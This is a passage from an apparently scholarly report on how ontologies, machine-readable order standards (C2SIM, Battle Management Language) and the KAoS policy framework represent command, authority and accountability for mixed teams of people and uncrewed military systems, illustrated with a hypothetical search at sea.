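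Some of the rules in the paper's prose are also missing from its terms. The paper states, as the Army does, that a subordinate commander should depart from a task that no longer serves the desired end state. The sample contains "mission" and "end state" but no relation between them, so a reasoner could not derive the rule.

Smith and colleagues also proposed four extensions. A geospatial ontology would cover physical features, such as hills and roads, and those that exist only because someone has declared them, such as a no-fly zone or the line between two units. An information ontology would sort more than 40 types of intelligence and the questions a commander has marked as critical. An operations ontology would classify offensive, defensive, stabilising and enabling operations. An effects ontology would divide the results of action into physical and psychological effects, and each of these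 into direct, indirect and cascading effects.

### Person, role, act and document

The six components group terms by what the commander is doing, so each one mixes different kinds of things. "Deciding and directing", for example, contains an act and several sorts of written instruction, and "assessment" contains a phase line, which is a line on a map. A reasoner can do little with such groups. It needs the terms sorted into categories that hold in any domain, which Smith's Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) supplies. BFO is an upper-level ontology that became established in the life sciences and is now an international standard. *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024) reports that over 600 open-source ontology projects use it.

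The Common Core Ontologies (CCO) are a middle layer between BFO and the specialist ontologies. They consist of eleven linked modules covering topics such as agents, events, information and artefacts, and every class in them descends from a class in BFO. CUBRC, a research company in Buffalo, began developing them in 2010 with funding from a U.S. intelligence research agency.

BFO first separates things that exist whole at every moment, such as an officer or a boat, from processes that unfold over time, such as a search. Some things exist only because something else does, such as a boat's mass or its gun's disposition to fire. The gun can lose that disposition only through a physical change. A role depends on circumstances outside its bearer, so a captain can lose her role without any physical change.

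The ontology puts information in its own category because the same content can exist in many copies. An order printed on paper and shown on a tablet is one piece of content with two bearers. CUBRC's *An Overview of the Common Core Ontologies* (2019) lists three ways content can be about something. A report describes an event, a name designates a person, and a plan prescribes an action. An order is therefore content that prescribes an act, and the ontology distinguishes it from the act, the officer who issued it, and the role in which the officer issued it.

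OWL relations can link only two things, which makes it hard to record when somebody held a role. To get around this, CCO treats gaining or losing a role as a dated event, and the period between as a stasis, a process in which some condition stays the same. CUBRC's example is Barack Obama gaining the role of president and keeping it for eight years. To find who commanded a ship on a given afternoon, a program looks for the stasis that covers that time. Jensen, De Colle and colleagues (2024), in *The Common Core Ontologies*, acknowledge that users dispute whether a stasis is a process at all, and that there is no clear pattern for what takes part in one. Two developers may therefore record the same period of command differently, and a query written for one set of records will miss the other.

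The modules also contain few logical rules, by design. For instance, CUBRC does not connect the class of persons to weight or occupation, because users with no data on either should not have to represent them. This makes the vocabulary easy to adopt, but a reasoner will detect a mistake about command only if users have added the rule that the mistake breaks.

### The search at sea as statements

In the example mission, a crewed boat and an uncrewed vessel each search half of a bay, and the commander is an officer called Lind. The table describes part of the mission using CCO's relations.

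| Subject | Relation | Object | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | bearer of | Commander role | Fact |
| Issuing of the order | has agent | Lind | Fact |
| Issuing of the order | realizes | Commander role | Fact |
| Search order | prescribes | Search of the bay | Plan |
| Search of the bay | has process part | Western search | Plan |
| Skipper | agent in | Eastern search | Plan |
| Uncrewed vessel | participates in | Western search | Plan |
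| Uncrewed vessel | participates in | Western search as carried out | Fact |
| Contact report | describes | Sighting of the launch | Fact |

The last column corresponds to a feature of the 2019 edition of CCO, which has a second copy of every relation for things that a plan prescribes but that may never happen. CUBRC's example is a plan that assigns the submarine USS Bremerton to a mission that USS Dallas then carries out. If the uncrewed vessel broke down and the boat searched both halves, comparing the plan with what happened would reveal the substitution, but not whether anyone had approved it.

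The order prescribes a search but does not by itself place a duty on anyone. The duty-holder has to be identified through the act's agent, and the western search has none. A participant is anything involved in an act, as a passenger is in a drive, while an agent contributes to it causally, as the driver does. CUBRC's guide counts only persons and organisations as agents, so a modeller who follows it must name a human agent for the western search or leave the agent unspecified. JC3IEDM lists both a vessel and a crew as resources, which obscures this choice.

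Leaving out the agent causes no error, however, because OWL treats a missing agent as unknown. If the modeller puts the vessel in the agent's place and has declared that only agents can fill that place, the reasoner infers that the vessel is an agent. It reports a contradiction only if another statement rules that out. What counts as an agent is also unsettled. Jensen and colleagues define agents as material things capable of performing acts directed by some directive information, and a vessel that carries out a stored mission plan seems to meet that definition.

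Unlike the force-structure model, these statements allow an inquiry into a shot at a fishing boat to start from the firing and work back through the acts that led to it, whoever performed them. The staff officer, the technician and the software firm, all missing from the chain of command above the vessel, can each appear as the agent in an act. An agent in this sense has causal responsibility, but accountability would still need a separate record.

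Representing permission to fire also requires additions. Lind can be the agent in an act of granting permission, and the act can have an output that names the launch and a thirty-minute interval. But a permission to fire does not prescribe firing, and the other two relations, describing and designating, do not express permission either. A modeller has to add something that means "permits", and a separate check that stops the gun from firing whenever the data contain no current permission.

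### Turning doctrine into definitions

By 2015 Smith was working with a larger group on the Joint Doctrine Ontology. Joint doctrine is the guidance that applies to all the U.S. services when they operate together, and its terms are defined in the Department of Defense's dictionary, then known as Joint Publication 1-02. Morosoff, Rudnicki and colleagues (2015), in *Joint Doctrine Ontology*, count 2,803 terms in the dictionary, from some 81 publications. They set out to formalise only these terms, whereas the designers of Battle Management Language had hoped to express a commander's intent formally.

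They found that the dictionary did not always follow the Joint Staff's own rules for definitions, such as the rule against circularity. It defined "operational area" as an overarching term for certain geographic areas, although an operational area is a place, not a term. It defined a subordinate command as, roughly, a command made up of the commander and everyone placed under it "by the authority establishing the subordinate command". This definition is circular, and it uses "authority" to mean whoever sets up the command, although elsewhere in doctrine authority is something a commander exercises.

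The remedy is a fixed form of definition, "an A is a B that Cs", in which B is the term's single parent. In this form, an operational area is a geographic area in which military operations take place. The existing definition of a theatre of operations already fits, since it describes an operational area that a geographic combatant commander defines for specific operations. Together the two definitions place theatres under operational areas and operational areas under geographic areas, so the hierarchy follows from the definitions. Software can also trace how definitions depend on each other. If the doctrine staff revises the definition of "base defense", a program can list every definition that uses the term, directly or through another term.

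Morosoff and colleagues build the ontology one joint publication at a time. They first add terms that the definitions use but the dictionary does not define. Then they rewrite all the definitions in the fixed form, still in English, and translate these into OWL. They give "commander" as an example of a missing term. In their analysis, every joint publication uses the word for an officer (a thing) whose appointment is to command (a process) an organisation (another thing) and to exercise authority (an attribute) over subordinates.

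This supplies what the 2009 sample lacked. Under BFO's categories, a commander is better defined as a person who bears a commander role than as a basic kind of person. Otherwise, a captain who hands over her ship would become a different kind of person.

Morosoff and colleagues also cite a rule from a joint doctrine publication on communications: people can conduct C2 without equipment, but equipment cannot perform C2 without people. An ontology that follows this rule represents an uncrewed vessel as a means of command and never as a participant in it.

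The evidence that such definitions help is indirect. Morosoff and colleagues describe two earlier Air Force Research Laboratory projects for U.S. Transportation Command that used similar rules. They report that in both projects, monitoring for critical information took 20 per cent fewer people and finding it took one to three days less. Each project combined the definitions with new software, in one case a machine-learning algorithm, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the definitions. The group planned to test the Joint Doctrine Ontology itself as the work went on.

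### Whether doctrine is a sound source

An ontology built from doctrine inherits its faults, one of which is that doctrine changes. The dictionary had a few hundred fewer terms in 2021 than in 2015. The Joint Doctrine Ontology is meant to mirror the dictionary and change with it. This keeps the definitions current, but a record from 2015 still uses the 2015 meanings. Morosoff and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, since even conscientious developers have to guess whether a specification uses a term's current definition or an earlier one. They suggest giving each term a web page with its history. CCO has a field for citing the doctrine that defines a term, but in OWL this field is an annotation, which reasoners ignore.

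The services also define "control" differently. In the Marine Corps manual that Smith and colleagues quote, control takes the form of feedback, a flow of information to the commander. The Army defines it as regulating forces, which is a process. The doctrine in *Meaningful Human Command* defines it as a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, which makes it an attribute of the commander. These definitions fall into different categories of BFO, so an ontology would need three separate terms and a rule for translating old data into them.

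Morosoff and colleagues can reasonably reply that, within the United States, joint doctrine takes precedence over service doctrine where the two conflict, unless the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has given more current and specific guidance. A developer therefore knows whose definition to use for a joint operation. The reply does not cover allies, who have their own doctrines and no duty to follow the American one, even though the differences cause the most trouble in shared operations.

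A deeper difficulty is that CUBRC tests every assertion in an ontology by whether it is true, while much of doctrine states what people should do. Critics call doctrine a loose guide that commanders abandon on first contact with the enemy. Morosoff and colleagues respond that it is authoritative unless a commander judges the circumstances to be exceptional, and that even then it supplies a shared frame of reference. This response works for terms such as "operational area", because a definition only fixes how people will use a word. It fails for a rule such as "a subordinate reports every contact", which is false if anyone forgets to report one. CCO already lets a modeller store such rules as information that prescribes conduct, and record separately what people did.

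Morosoff and colleagues also argue that doctrine's main categories last because new equipment does not change the basic realities of war, and that a new information system may give a commander more information without changing its basic role. That fairly described the systems of 2015, but a vessel that chooses its own track fits the description less easily. If a later edition of joint doctrine accepted that a machine could perform some part of C2, rewriting one definition would not be enough, because the ontology's maintainers would have to move the vessel from equipment to agents.

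### The 2024 baseline decision

Officials responsible for data in the U.S. military and intelligence agencies had been moving towards a common ontology for years. An intelligence working group drafted a recommendation for a shared top-level ontology in 2015 and 2016. Five people revived the effort in 2019 and included the Defense Department, and in April 2023 the two sides signed terms of reference for a joint Ontology Working Group. Limbaugh and Rohr (2024), in *The DoD/IC Ontology Working Group*, stress that the group makes recommendations and does not try to dictate compliance.

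On 25 January 2024 Lori Wade and Craig Martell issued a memorandum that made BFO and CCO "baseline standards" for formal ontology in the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, on behalf of the two communities' data councils. *Federal agencies adopt resource developed by UB ontologists* (Gambini 2024), an article from the ontologists' own university, reports that engineering projects in all these agencies will rely on the standards. John Beverley, a Buffalo philosopher who works on both ontologies, told Gambini that earlier contractors had solved the problem of combining data for only one system at a time. According to CUBRC's *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data*, the councils "direct" the use of the baselines, but the working group's terms of reference describe voluntary best practices and leave data professionals free to choose their own modelling approaches. A baseline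 for formal ontologies also does not require an office to build an ontology.

In March 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released a draft of *Moving to a Canonical Controlled Vocabulary Model* (2024) for review, aiming to make data comparable across the department. The IEEE, an engineering standards body, had been reviewing CCO since 2022 as a possible first standard for mid-level ontologies. Researchers have begun to build on BFO and CCO. For example, *Towards an ontology of state actors in cyberspace* (De Colle, 2024) sets out a plan for linking records of cyber operations to the states and laws involved. The working group, now called the National Security Ontology Working Group, is leading development of the National Security Ontology Foundry, a shared repository based on BFO and CCO.

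The department still uses other foundations. The DoD CIO's *DODAF*, the department's framework for describing its architectures, is based on IDEAS, a formal ontology that the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Sweden developed in coordination with NATO. The British government has its own Information Exchange Standard, which is compatible with BFO in principle, although nobody has yet finished formally aligning the two.

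### What a survey of 63 ontologies found

*Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues, 2026) covers 63 public OWL ontologies, collected mostly in late 2025. Fifteen concern cybersecurity and eight concern smart homes, buildings and cities. The paper classes one as agentic and two as robotics. These counts are rough, because the collection excludes ontologies that armed forces keep private and some ontologies could fit several categories. Still, they suggest that developers have few published vocabularies to choose from for machines that act.

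LogMap, a program that proposes matches between the terms of two ontologies, then compared 1,653 pairs. This is the number of pairs among 58 ontologies rather than 63, perhaps because a few are counted under two headings. LogMap found no match in 1,006 pairs (61 per cent), one match in 213, and ten or more in only 95. Among the cybersecurity ontologies alone, 37 per cent of pairs had no match. Some pairs have little in common, but in others LogMap may have missed terms with the same meaning.

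For a closer test, Dilworth and colleagues chose eight pairs with many proposed matches. They preferred pairs with fewer identically named terms, so that comparing spellings would not be enough. Two pairs come from cybersecurity and three from smart environments. The other three pair JC3IEDM with a vocabulary for mobile phone applications, one for building equipment, and CCO's module for facilities.

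Several matching programs were then run on each pair, and their results differed widely. For JC3IEDM and the phone vocabulary, LogMap proposed 234 matches and AML proposed 34, and only 11 matches were common to all eight families of programs. Matches proposed by at least two families were checked by hand, along with matches that only one family had found. Between 67 and 94 per cent of the shared proposals were correct, depending on the pair. Of LogMap's 199 unique proposals for the phone vocabulary, 97 per cent were correct, so accepting only matches found by two programs would have lost most of the valid ones.

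The correct matches became a reference list for testing new programs. The researchers call it partial because it cannot contain a match that every program missed. They did most of the checking themselves and plan a wider review by domain experts. The list has 44 matches between JC3IEDM and the CCO facilities module, which are a small first link between NATO's model and the American baseline. These matches concern buildings and installations, and none of the eight ontology pairs tests whether two ontologies agree about who may give an order.

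Dilworth and colleagues also merged each pair, using the matches as links, and ran a reasoner over the result. In the merger of two cybersecurity ontologies, STIX and D3FEND, about 70 per cent of the classes could no longer have any members without contradiction. This happened even with the matches that people had checked, so the team repaired the list of matches before releasing it as a test. D3FEND, whose funders include the National Security Agency, is one of the ontologies that De Colle had scored at zero for use of a top-level ontology.

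None of the three mergers with JC3IEDM produced impossible classes, but the models may still disagree. The OWL version of JC3IEDM has 2,922 classes and does not state that any two of them exclude each other, and a reasoner usually needs such statements to find impossible classes. If a matching program equated JC3IEDM's organisations with its materiel, the reasoner would probably find nothing wrong on that side of the merger.

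## Orders that machines can read: Battle Management Language and C2SIM

Smith's ontologies classify an order as content that prescribes an act, but a simulator or robot also has to receive the order and carry it out. Most orders are largely prose. The five-paragraph format supplies headings, but officers write freely under them and expect the reader to fill the gaps. Manzoor, Ceusters and Smith note in *Referent Tracking for Command and Control Messaging Systems* that this free text carries the most critical information in command, including the commander's intent, but is inadequate for simulations and robots.

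The gap is obvious in exercises where a staff commands simulated units from its own command system. The NATO Research and Technology Organisation's *2010 Coalition Battle Management Language Workshop* (2010), the record of a meeting with participants from twelve nations, describes most links between command systems and simulators as one-way. The simulator sent information to the staff, but operators had to enter the staff's orders into the simulator by hand. The U.S. Army had an adapter that worked in both directions, but it connected one simulator, OneSAF, to American systems. A coalition needed a standard that any nation's command system and any simulator could share.

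### A grammar for orders

A Battle Management Language (BML) is a language for plans, orders and reports that both people and software can interpret without ambiguity. The U.S. Army was already developing BMLs by 2004. That year, participants at a meeting of the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), a standards body, proposed merging the Army's projects with other nations' work into a Coalition BML (C-BML).

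*Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) Phase 1 Specification Development* (Blais, Diallo and colleagues, 2008) describes a plan with three phases. The first took its vocabulary from JC3IEDM, NATO's data model, and grouped the terms under the "five Ws" (who, what, when, where and why), but set no rules for combining them. The second would add a formal grammar, and the third an ontology, so that systems would share the meanings of terms as well as their form.

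A formal grammar has four parts. Terminal symbols are the words of the language, and non-terminal symbols stand for parts of a sentence. Productions are rules for replacing a non-terminal with other symbols, and the start symbol is where the replacing begins. Blais and colleagues suggest the five Ws as the first non-terminals. In an order, "who" has to be split into the tasker, who gives the order, and the taskee, who must carry it out. A much simplified grammar for the example mission, in which Lind sends two craft to look for a launch, might begin like this:

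- Order → Tasker Taskee What Where When Why
- Tasker → Party
- Taskee → Party
- Party → Lind | skipper | crewed boat | uncrewed vessel
- What → search | move | return

Where, When and Why would have similar rules. A program begins with "Order", replaces it with the six symbols, and checks whether the words of the message fit each symbol in turn. It accepts "Lind, uncrewed vessel, search, western half, by nightfall, to locate the launch". It rejects "Search the western half by nightfall" because the message lacks a tasker, a taskee and a purpose, whereas an OWL reasoner would accept these omissions.

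This grammar also accepts an order in which the uncrewed vessel tasks Lind, because its rules cover only the form of an order. The designer could prevent this by listing separately who may be a tasker. But that list would not change when Lind hands over command, and it could not express the limits on the skipper's power over the vessel.

How much detail an order needs depends on who receives it. In German doctrine, *Auftragstaktik* means giving subordinates an objective and leaving the method to them. A robot without planning software may need the same task broken into steps it can execute directly. A battle management language has to support both kinds of order, because "search the western half" could be enough for one vessel but unusable by another that can't plan its own search.

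The German institute FKIE developed the Command and Control Lexical Grammar, a grammar for machine-readable orders. In 2007 a NATO research group, MSG-048, connected Dutch, Norwegian and American command systems to simulators and demonstrated the result at a training conference. Two of the three command systems used an FKIE editor based on the grammar. SISO published a C-BML standard in 2014, but it covered only the first phase.

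### One order, element by element

The trials used a version called the Joint Battle Management Language (JBML), which the C4I Center at George Mason University was developing. Manzoor and colleagues take apart a short JBML order, whose main elements are these:

| Element | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TaskeeWho | 2TF A TEAM | The unit that must act |
| WhatCode | MOVE | The action |
| First WhereLocation | 39.957 north, 48.910 east | Where the move starts |
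| Second WhereLocation | 39.989 north, 48.906 east | Where it ends, about 3.6 kilometres further north |
| StartTimeQualifier | NLT | "No later than" |
| DateTime | 110800ZAUG2025 | 08:00 Greenwich time on 11 August 2025 |

Each location also has a height in a field called ElevationAGL, where AGL stands for "above ground level". This label prevents the confusion over heights that Curts and Campbell described. Three elements, OrderPush, Task and GroundTask, enclose everything else.

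The sample has no tasker and no purpose. A platoon leader who received it on paper would probably ask who wanted the move and why, but a simulator can execute it as it stands.

Some of the tags stand for things in the world, such as the unit, while others only organise the message. The XML does not distinguish the two, so a program can confuse data with what the data represent. Manzoor and colleagues consider this harmless when the data are accurate, but dangerous in intelligence work, where reports are often uncertain or deliberately false. Their prototype, the C2-Test-Ontology, links the tags to classes such as MilitaryUnit and MilitaryMission. A program uses the ontology to translate each message into statements for a database that gives every unit, place, mission and event its own identifier.

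The program first treats every XML element as a relation between two numbered nodes. In the sample order, this gives the same start time two numbers and makes "Task" a relation, although a task is something that a unit does.

Rules then correct the graph. One rule matches any node that follows a Task element and then a GroundTask element, and adds the statement that this node is a military mission. Another replaces the four statements that together express "start no later than 08:00" with three. In the resulting graph, mission 1004 is assigned to unit 1005, the unit moves along line 1009, and the mission starts at event 1015.

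If a second order arrives for 2TF A TEAM, the program at first gives the unit a new number, 2005. A third kind of rule finds the name already in the database and changes the number to 1005, so both orders refer to the same unit. Validation rules can then compare the orders. If the second requires the team to start from somewhere other than its recorded position, the program warns the receiver of a possible inconsistency. A grammar that checks one message at a time could not detect this.

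Manzoor and colleagues acknowledge that such a warning may have another cause, such as two units with the same name or a typing error. They present the rules as examples, and two would not work as printed. The rule for start times classifies the mission itself as a time event, and the validation rule misspells a relation, so that rule would never match anything. A full set of logical rules would let a reasoner catch the first mistake, but the prototype's developers left that for future work.

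The link to an ontology does not settle what kind of thing a taskee may be. A rule that classified everything named in TaskeeWho as a military unit would also classify an uncrewed vessel named there as one.

### The C2SIM standard

In September 2014 SISO commissioned a group to replace C-BML and an older standard, the Military Scenario Definition Language, which describes the starting situation of a simulation. Pullen, Corner and colleagues (2019), in *Command and Control System to Simulation System Interoperation*, give several reasons. The two standards had different data models and did not fit together well. C-BML supplied components for messages without standardising the messages themselves, and like JC3IEDM it concentrated on land manoeuvre. The replacement, C2SIM, became a SISO standard in 2020. It covers robotic and autonomous systems as well as command systems and simulators.

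The developers first drew the model in the Unified Modeling Language, but in spring 2017 they found this too limited and moved to OWL. C-BML had planned to add an ontology last, whereas C2SIM generates its message format from one. A conversion program turns the ontology into an XML schema, and systems exchange XML messages that must fit the schema. A missing compulsory field is therefore an error, as in a database, and systems can exchange orders without running a reasoner on them. Pullen and colleagues expect the ontology to support inference in the future.

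The core ontology has three parts. One defines the structure of messages, another defines the information needed to start a scenario, and the third defines the content, which includes actions, entities and physical properties. Tasks are a kind of action and form the main part of an order. Some entities are Actors, which can perform tasks, issue orders and send reports. Messages such as orders and reports name a sender and a receiver, both Actors.

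The definition of an Actor covers both a commander who issues orders and an uncrewed vessel that performs tasks, but the U.S. force-structure model and joint doctrine classify the vessel as equipment. The broad definition suits a simulator, where software plays every role. For real forces, the developer has to add a rule that some Actors may receive orders but not issue them.

Before a scenario starts, a controller requests every system's definitions of units, map graphics and other objects. A server merges the definitions and sends the full list to all systems, together with a map showing which system runs each object. Simulators and robotic systems keep the identifiers and the information about superior and subordinate units, so a name in a later order refers to the same unit in every system. The C2-Test-Ontology relied on matching names after the messages arrived to identify units.

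The C2SIM core is general enough for police or emergency services, and extensions add military concepts in layers on top of it. The Standard Military Extension adds the sides in a conflict, NATO's codes for types of unit, and more detailed observations for reports. The Land Operations Extension adds plans, which consist of phases that can contain other phases. A phase can start when an event occurs, when another phase is completed, or when an order is given. Each extension imports the layer below without changing it, so two groups can work independently, but people have to resolve any conflicts when they combine the results.

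### An extension for autonomous systems

*C2SIM Operationalization Extended to Autonomous Systems* describes an extension from NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence. Its developers started with a scenario in which uncrewed ground vehicles escort a platoon through a city while a swarm of drones looks for threats, and hostile drones then appear. They listed every message the scenario required, added the missing terms to the ontology and generated a new XML schema.

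The content of an order depended on how much the machines could decide for themselves. The developers reduced seven levels of autonomy to three.

| Autonomy | What the order contains | What the ground vehicles do about a hostile drone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A detailed route, which separate planning software computes | Move, jam or fire only on a specific order |
| Medium | A few waypoints | Jam it at a distance and fire when it comes close; wait for an order before attacking or withdrawing |
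| High | Only the destination | Decide whether to fire, jam or retreat; people learn of it at the end of the mission |

At the medium level, people can in principle veto the machine's actions, but they have little time to do so when a vehicle fires on a close drone without waiting for an order. The developers built each level into the simulated vehicles' behaviour, so an order with no instructions about weapons could lead one vehicle to fire and another not to.

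The level of autonomy also affects how much the messages record. At low autonomy they show each movement that someone ordered, but at high autonomy they show only a destination and whatever the machines report afterwards, so the record is least detailed where the machines have made most of the decisions. Even at low autonomy, planning software adds the route to an order that a person wrote. Unless the system keeps both the original order and the version with the route, an investigator might attribute the whole order to the person.

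### What the trials tested

The Centre first tested the extension with its own air simulator and ground simulator. Orders for conventional land units and uncrewed vehicles worked together in one message. The vehicles were simulated. The testers used an order editor instead of a real command system because most members of the NATO group did not yet have one with a C2SIM interface.

Parts of the demonstrator then went to the 2019 Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX), where NATO members test whether their systems work together. The NATO group MSG-145 used the exercise, and a smaller one of its own, to validate the draft standard. Teams from eight nations prepared interfaces for six simulators and one command system. The Centre reported that its extension worked in both settings.

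*Lessons Learned Implementing the C2SIM Standard* gives a more qualified account of the same exercise. The U.S. Army's Redstone Test Center connected the OneSAF simulator and found that C2SIM reduced the need for people to operate the simulation, since military role-players could control it from real command devices. But the orders produced only very limited behaviours. Engineers had to hard-code many settings in the interface, so the person giving the order could not change them. The paper attributes these limits partly to the standard still being a draft and recommends adding more fields to the messages.

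These trials mainly tested communication. A simulated unit passes if it receives a valid order and starts moving, even if the commander would have wanted it to take another road. The hard-coded settings show how easily this can happen, because engineers have to choose whatever the message leaves out.

TNO's *C2SIM Specification*, a guide from a Dutch research organisation, still listed the 2020 editions of the core standard and the land extension in April 2026. TNO stresses that the standard specifies what information systems exchange, but not how they send it. It quotes a NATO group's aim that coalition members should connect their systems "simply by turning them on and authenticating". TNO's *C2SIM Server* succeeds the George Mason University server that passed messages between systems in the 2019 trials. OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home*, a page of free tools, offers software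 for CWIX 2023 and 2024, including a trial schema for a further NATO group. Much of the development since 2020 has therefore been in software and draft schemas.

### The search at sea as messages

In the example mission, Lind's order and the uncrewed vessel's first contact report could look like this, with plain labels instead of the standard's tags:

| Part | Order | Contact report |
|---|---|---|
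| Sender | Lind | Uncrewed vessel |
| Receiver | Crewed boat; uncrewed vessel | Staff officer |
| Taskee | One task for each craft | None |
| What | Search | Sighting of a motor launch |
| Where | Eastern half for the boat, western half for the vessel | Position of the launch |
| When | Now until nightfall | Time of the sighting |
| Why | To establish whether the launch is in the area | None |

The message form shows the flow of information well. Each report has a sender, a receiver and a time, so a program can check whether the vessel reported a contact within five minutes of sighting it. The program cannot check for contacts that the vessel's sensors picked up but its software discarded, because no message exists for them.

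C2SIM can also come closer than JC3IEDM to representing the rule on force. A staff officer could write "fire on the launch" as a separate phase of the plan, with an order from Lind as its trigger. If no order arrives, the phase does not start, so silence counts as refusal, as the example requires. A refusal cannot start the phase either, whereas it could release the gun with the linked actions in JC3IEDM. But another rule has to end the permission after thirty minutes, and the vessel's software has to verify that the order came from Lind, since any Actor can send one.

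The same check would have to let the skipper redirect the vessel within the search area but not order it to fire. The standard can carry the skipper's order, but whoever programs the vessel has to encode which orders it will accept from whom. When the staff officer moves the line between the two halves in Lind's name, the message can name either the officer or Lind as sender, but neither choice records that the officer acted on Lind's authority.

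The taskee field has a different effect for each kind of recipient. Naming the crewed boat places a duty on its skipper, who can answer for a failure. A simulator moves a symbol on a map. An uncrewed vessel runs whatever behaviour its developers linked to the word "search", and if that behaviour covers the water badly, the vessel has not neglected a duty. As with JC3IEDM's list of resources, the message identifies the person responsible for the uncrewed vessel's task only if the staff also names an operator.

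There is a good argument for keeping the field the same for all three, because a staff can then rehearse an order in a simulator and send it unchanged to real units, which is a large part of the standard's purpose. Nobody has to answer for a collision in the rehearsal. The uniform field becomes a problem only when the order goes to a real machine and the staff assumes that "taskee" still means somebody with a duty.

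C2SIM has some means of expressing refusal. Its message header takes elements from the Agent Communication Language, a standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. That language includes a message type for refusing a request and giving the reason. A vessel could use such a message to decline an order to leave the search area. But the order does not specify when the vessel should refuse, and a refusal shows only that some condition in the vessel's software was met, not whether that condition was sensible.

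Initiative is harder, for example when the launch leaves the area while the radio is down. The message includes the purpose of the search, but if the "why" field is a line of text, most software can only store it. A developer could add a phase, "follow the launch", triggered by the launch's departure. The vessel would then be carrying out a plan made in advance, but the Army's idea of initiative concerns unplanned events.

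If the vessel fires on a fishing boat, a complete message log would show Lind's order, any redirection by the skipper and the vessel's reports, with the time of each. Such logs are practical to keep, since OpenC2SIM has published server logs from the 2019 tests. The start-up data can also name a terrain file and the system that uses it, which might reveal that the vessel had the wrong chart, but not which technician loaded it. The log also would not show who had to answer to whom. An investigator would have to get that from the list of superior and subordinate units, which the systems received before the search began and which may have been out of date by the time of the shot.

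## KAoS: permissions and duties for mixed teams of people and machines

With C2SIM, an uncrewed vessel's own program contains the rules about whose orders it accepts, where its operators can't easily inspect or change them. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (2006), cite an uncrewed aircraft that followed an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. Its operators knew the taxiing speed limit, but the aircraft's software did not contain it.

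KAoS, a framework from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, keeps the rules for permissions and duties outside the machine's own program. People write the rules with terms from an OWL ontology, and separate software checks the machine's actions against them. One rule can then cover machines from several makers, and an operator can change it while the machines are working. Research offices of the U.S. Army, Navy and Air Force sponsored much of the development.

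### Four types of policy

Each rule in KAoS is a policy, which its developers define as an "enforceable, well-specified constraint" on how an actor performs a machine-executable action in a given situation. Authorization policies concern permission and obligation policies concern duty, and both kinds can be positive or negative.

| Type | Effect | Example from the search at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Permits an action | The skipper may redirect the uncrewed vessel within the search area |
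| Negative authorization | Forbids an action | The uncrewed vessel may not leave the search area |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | Each craft must report a contact to the staff officer within five minutes |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | A craft need not report a contact that the other craft has already reported |

Waiving a duty does not forbid the act, so the boat may still report a contact that the vessel has reported. An obligation also has a trigger, which in this case is the sighting of a contact.

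*New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) describes a core ontology of more than 100 classes and properties, covering actors, actions, groups, places, states, past events and the policies themselves. Developers place their own terms beneath these, so "fire gun" would be a kind of action and "uncrewed vessel" a kind of actor. This lets an operator write general policies, such as one requiring robots to warn people before moving. If the ontology lists beeping and flashing lights as kinds of warning, each robot can use whichever it has, and the policy also covers robots that join later.

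In KAoS, as in C2SIM, the class of actors includes people and machines. *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services* (2003), by Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, says that most software agents may perform only ordinary actions. Only authorised people and certain parts of the KAoS infrastructure may act on the rules themselves, for example by approving a policy. C2SIM leaves restrictions of this kind to developers.

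KAoS represents each policy in OWL as an instance of one of the four types, which points to the class of actions it controls. For the skipper's permission, this class would contain every change the skipper makes to the uncrewed vessel's course with a destination inside the search area. An OWL reasoner can work out whether two such classes overlap, but KAoS's own programs work out the consequences of calling one of them forbidden, because KAoS does not add "may" or "must" to OWL itself.

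### Writing and ranking the rules

An administrator writes policies in a graphical tool that starts from a generic sentence: "[Actor] is [constrained] to perform [controlled action] which has [any attributes]". Each bracketed phrase links to a list of ontology terms, which the tool narrows to suit the choices already made. The tool then generates the policy in OWL.

Two further features of KAoS help with the rule on force in the example mission. A policy can depend on history, so the staff could permit a craft to fire only if Lind, the commander, has granted permission within the last thirty minutes. The permission then lapses without anyone withdrawing it. KAoS can also compare two attributes of an action, which OWL cannot do. For instance, a policy can stop employees from using printers that belong to other departments. The staff would need a similar comparison to ensure that the craft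 fires only at the target Lind named. Uszok and colleagues give no example that combines a comparison with a history condition, so the staff might have to write a new policy for each target.

Policies can conflict in three ways: one permits what another forbids, one requires what another waives, or one requires what another forbids. When an administrator adds a policy, the reasoner checks whether the class of actions it governs overlaps with those of existing policies. If the new policy conflicts with one of the same rank, KAoS rejects the new policy and suggests changes. If the ranks differ, both can stay and the higher-ranked one prevails.

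At first, administrators gave each policy a numerical rank. This made checking fast, but people struggled to choose meaningful numbers and keep track of them. By 2008 the developers were adding other criteria, including who authorised the policy, when they created it, and how specific it is. The choice of criterion affects which order takes effect. If Lind closes a channel in the morning and the skipper opens it in the afternoon, ranking by who authorised each policy keeps the channel closed, while ranking by date opens it.

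The 2003 version could also rewrite the lower-ranked policy so that it no longer conflicted. Bradshaw and colleagues show this with a case from a coalition experiment sponsored by DARPA, the U.S. defence research agency. Arabello, a fictitious country, has a policy that forbids members of its headquarters to communicate with anyone outside. It then joins a coalition hunting a submarine, and a higher-ranked policy permits its intelligence agent to send the coalition reports on one class of enemy submarine.

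Each policy covers a set of actors, a set of destinations and a set of contents. If the prohibition covers A₁ × D₁ × C₁ and the permission covers A₂ × D₂ × C₂, KAoS replaces the prohibition with the parts that the permission does not touch:

- (A₁ \ A₂) × D₁ × C₁, so all other members still may not communicate outside;
- (A₁ ∩ A₂) × (D₁ \ D₂) × C₁, so the intelligence agent may not write to outsiders who do not belong to the coalition;
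- (A₁ ∩ A₂) × (D₁ ∩ D₂) × (C₁ \ C₂), so the agent may not send the coalition anything except the permitted reports.

The three parts do not overlap with each other or with the permission, and the four together cover exactly what the original prohibition covered. KAoS keeps a pointer to the original so it can restore that prohibition if someone later deletes the permission.

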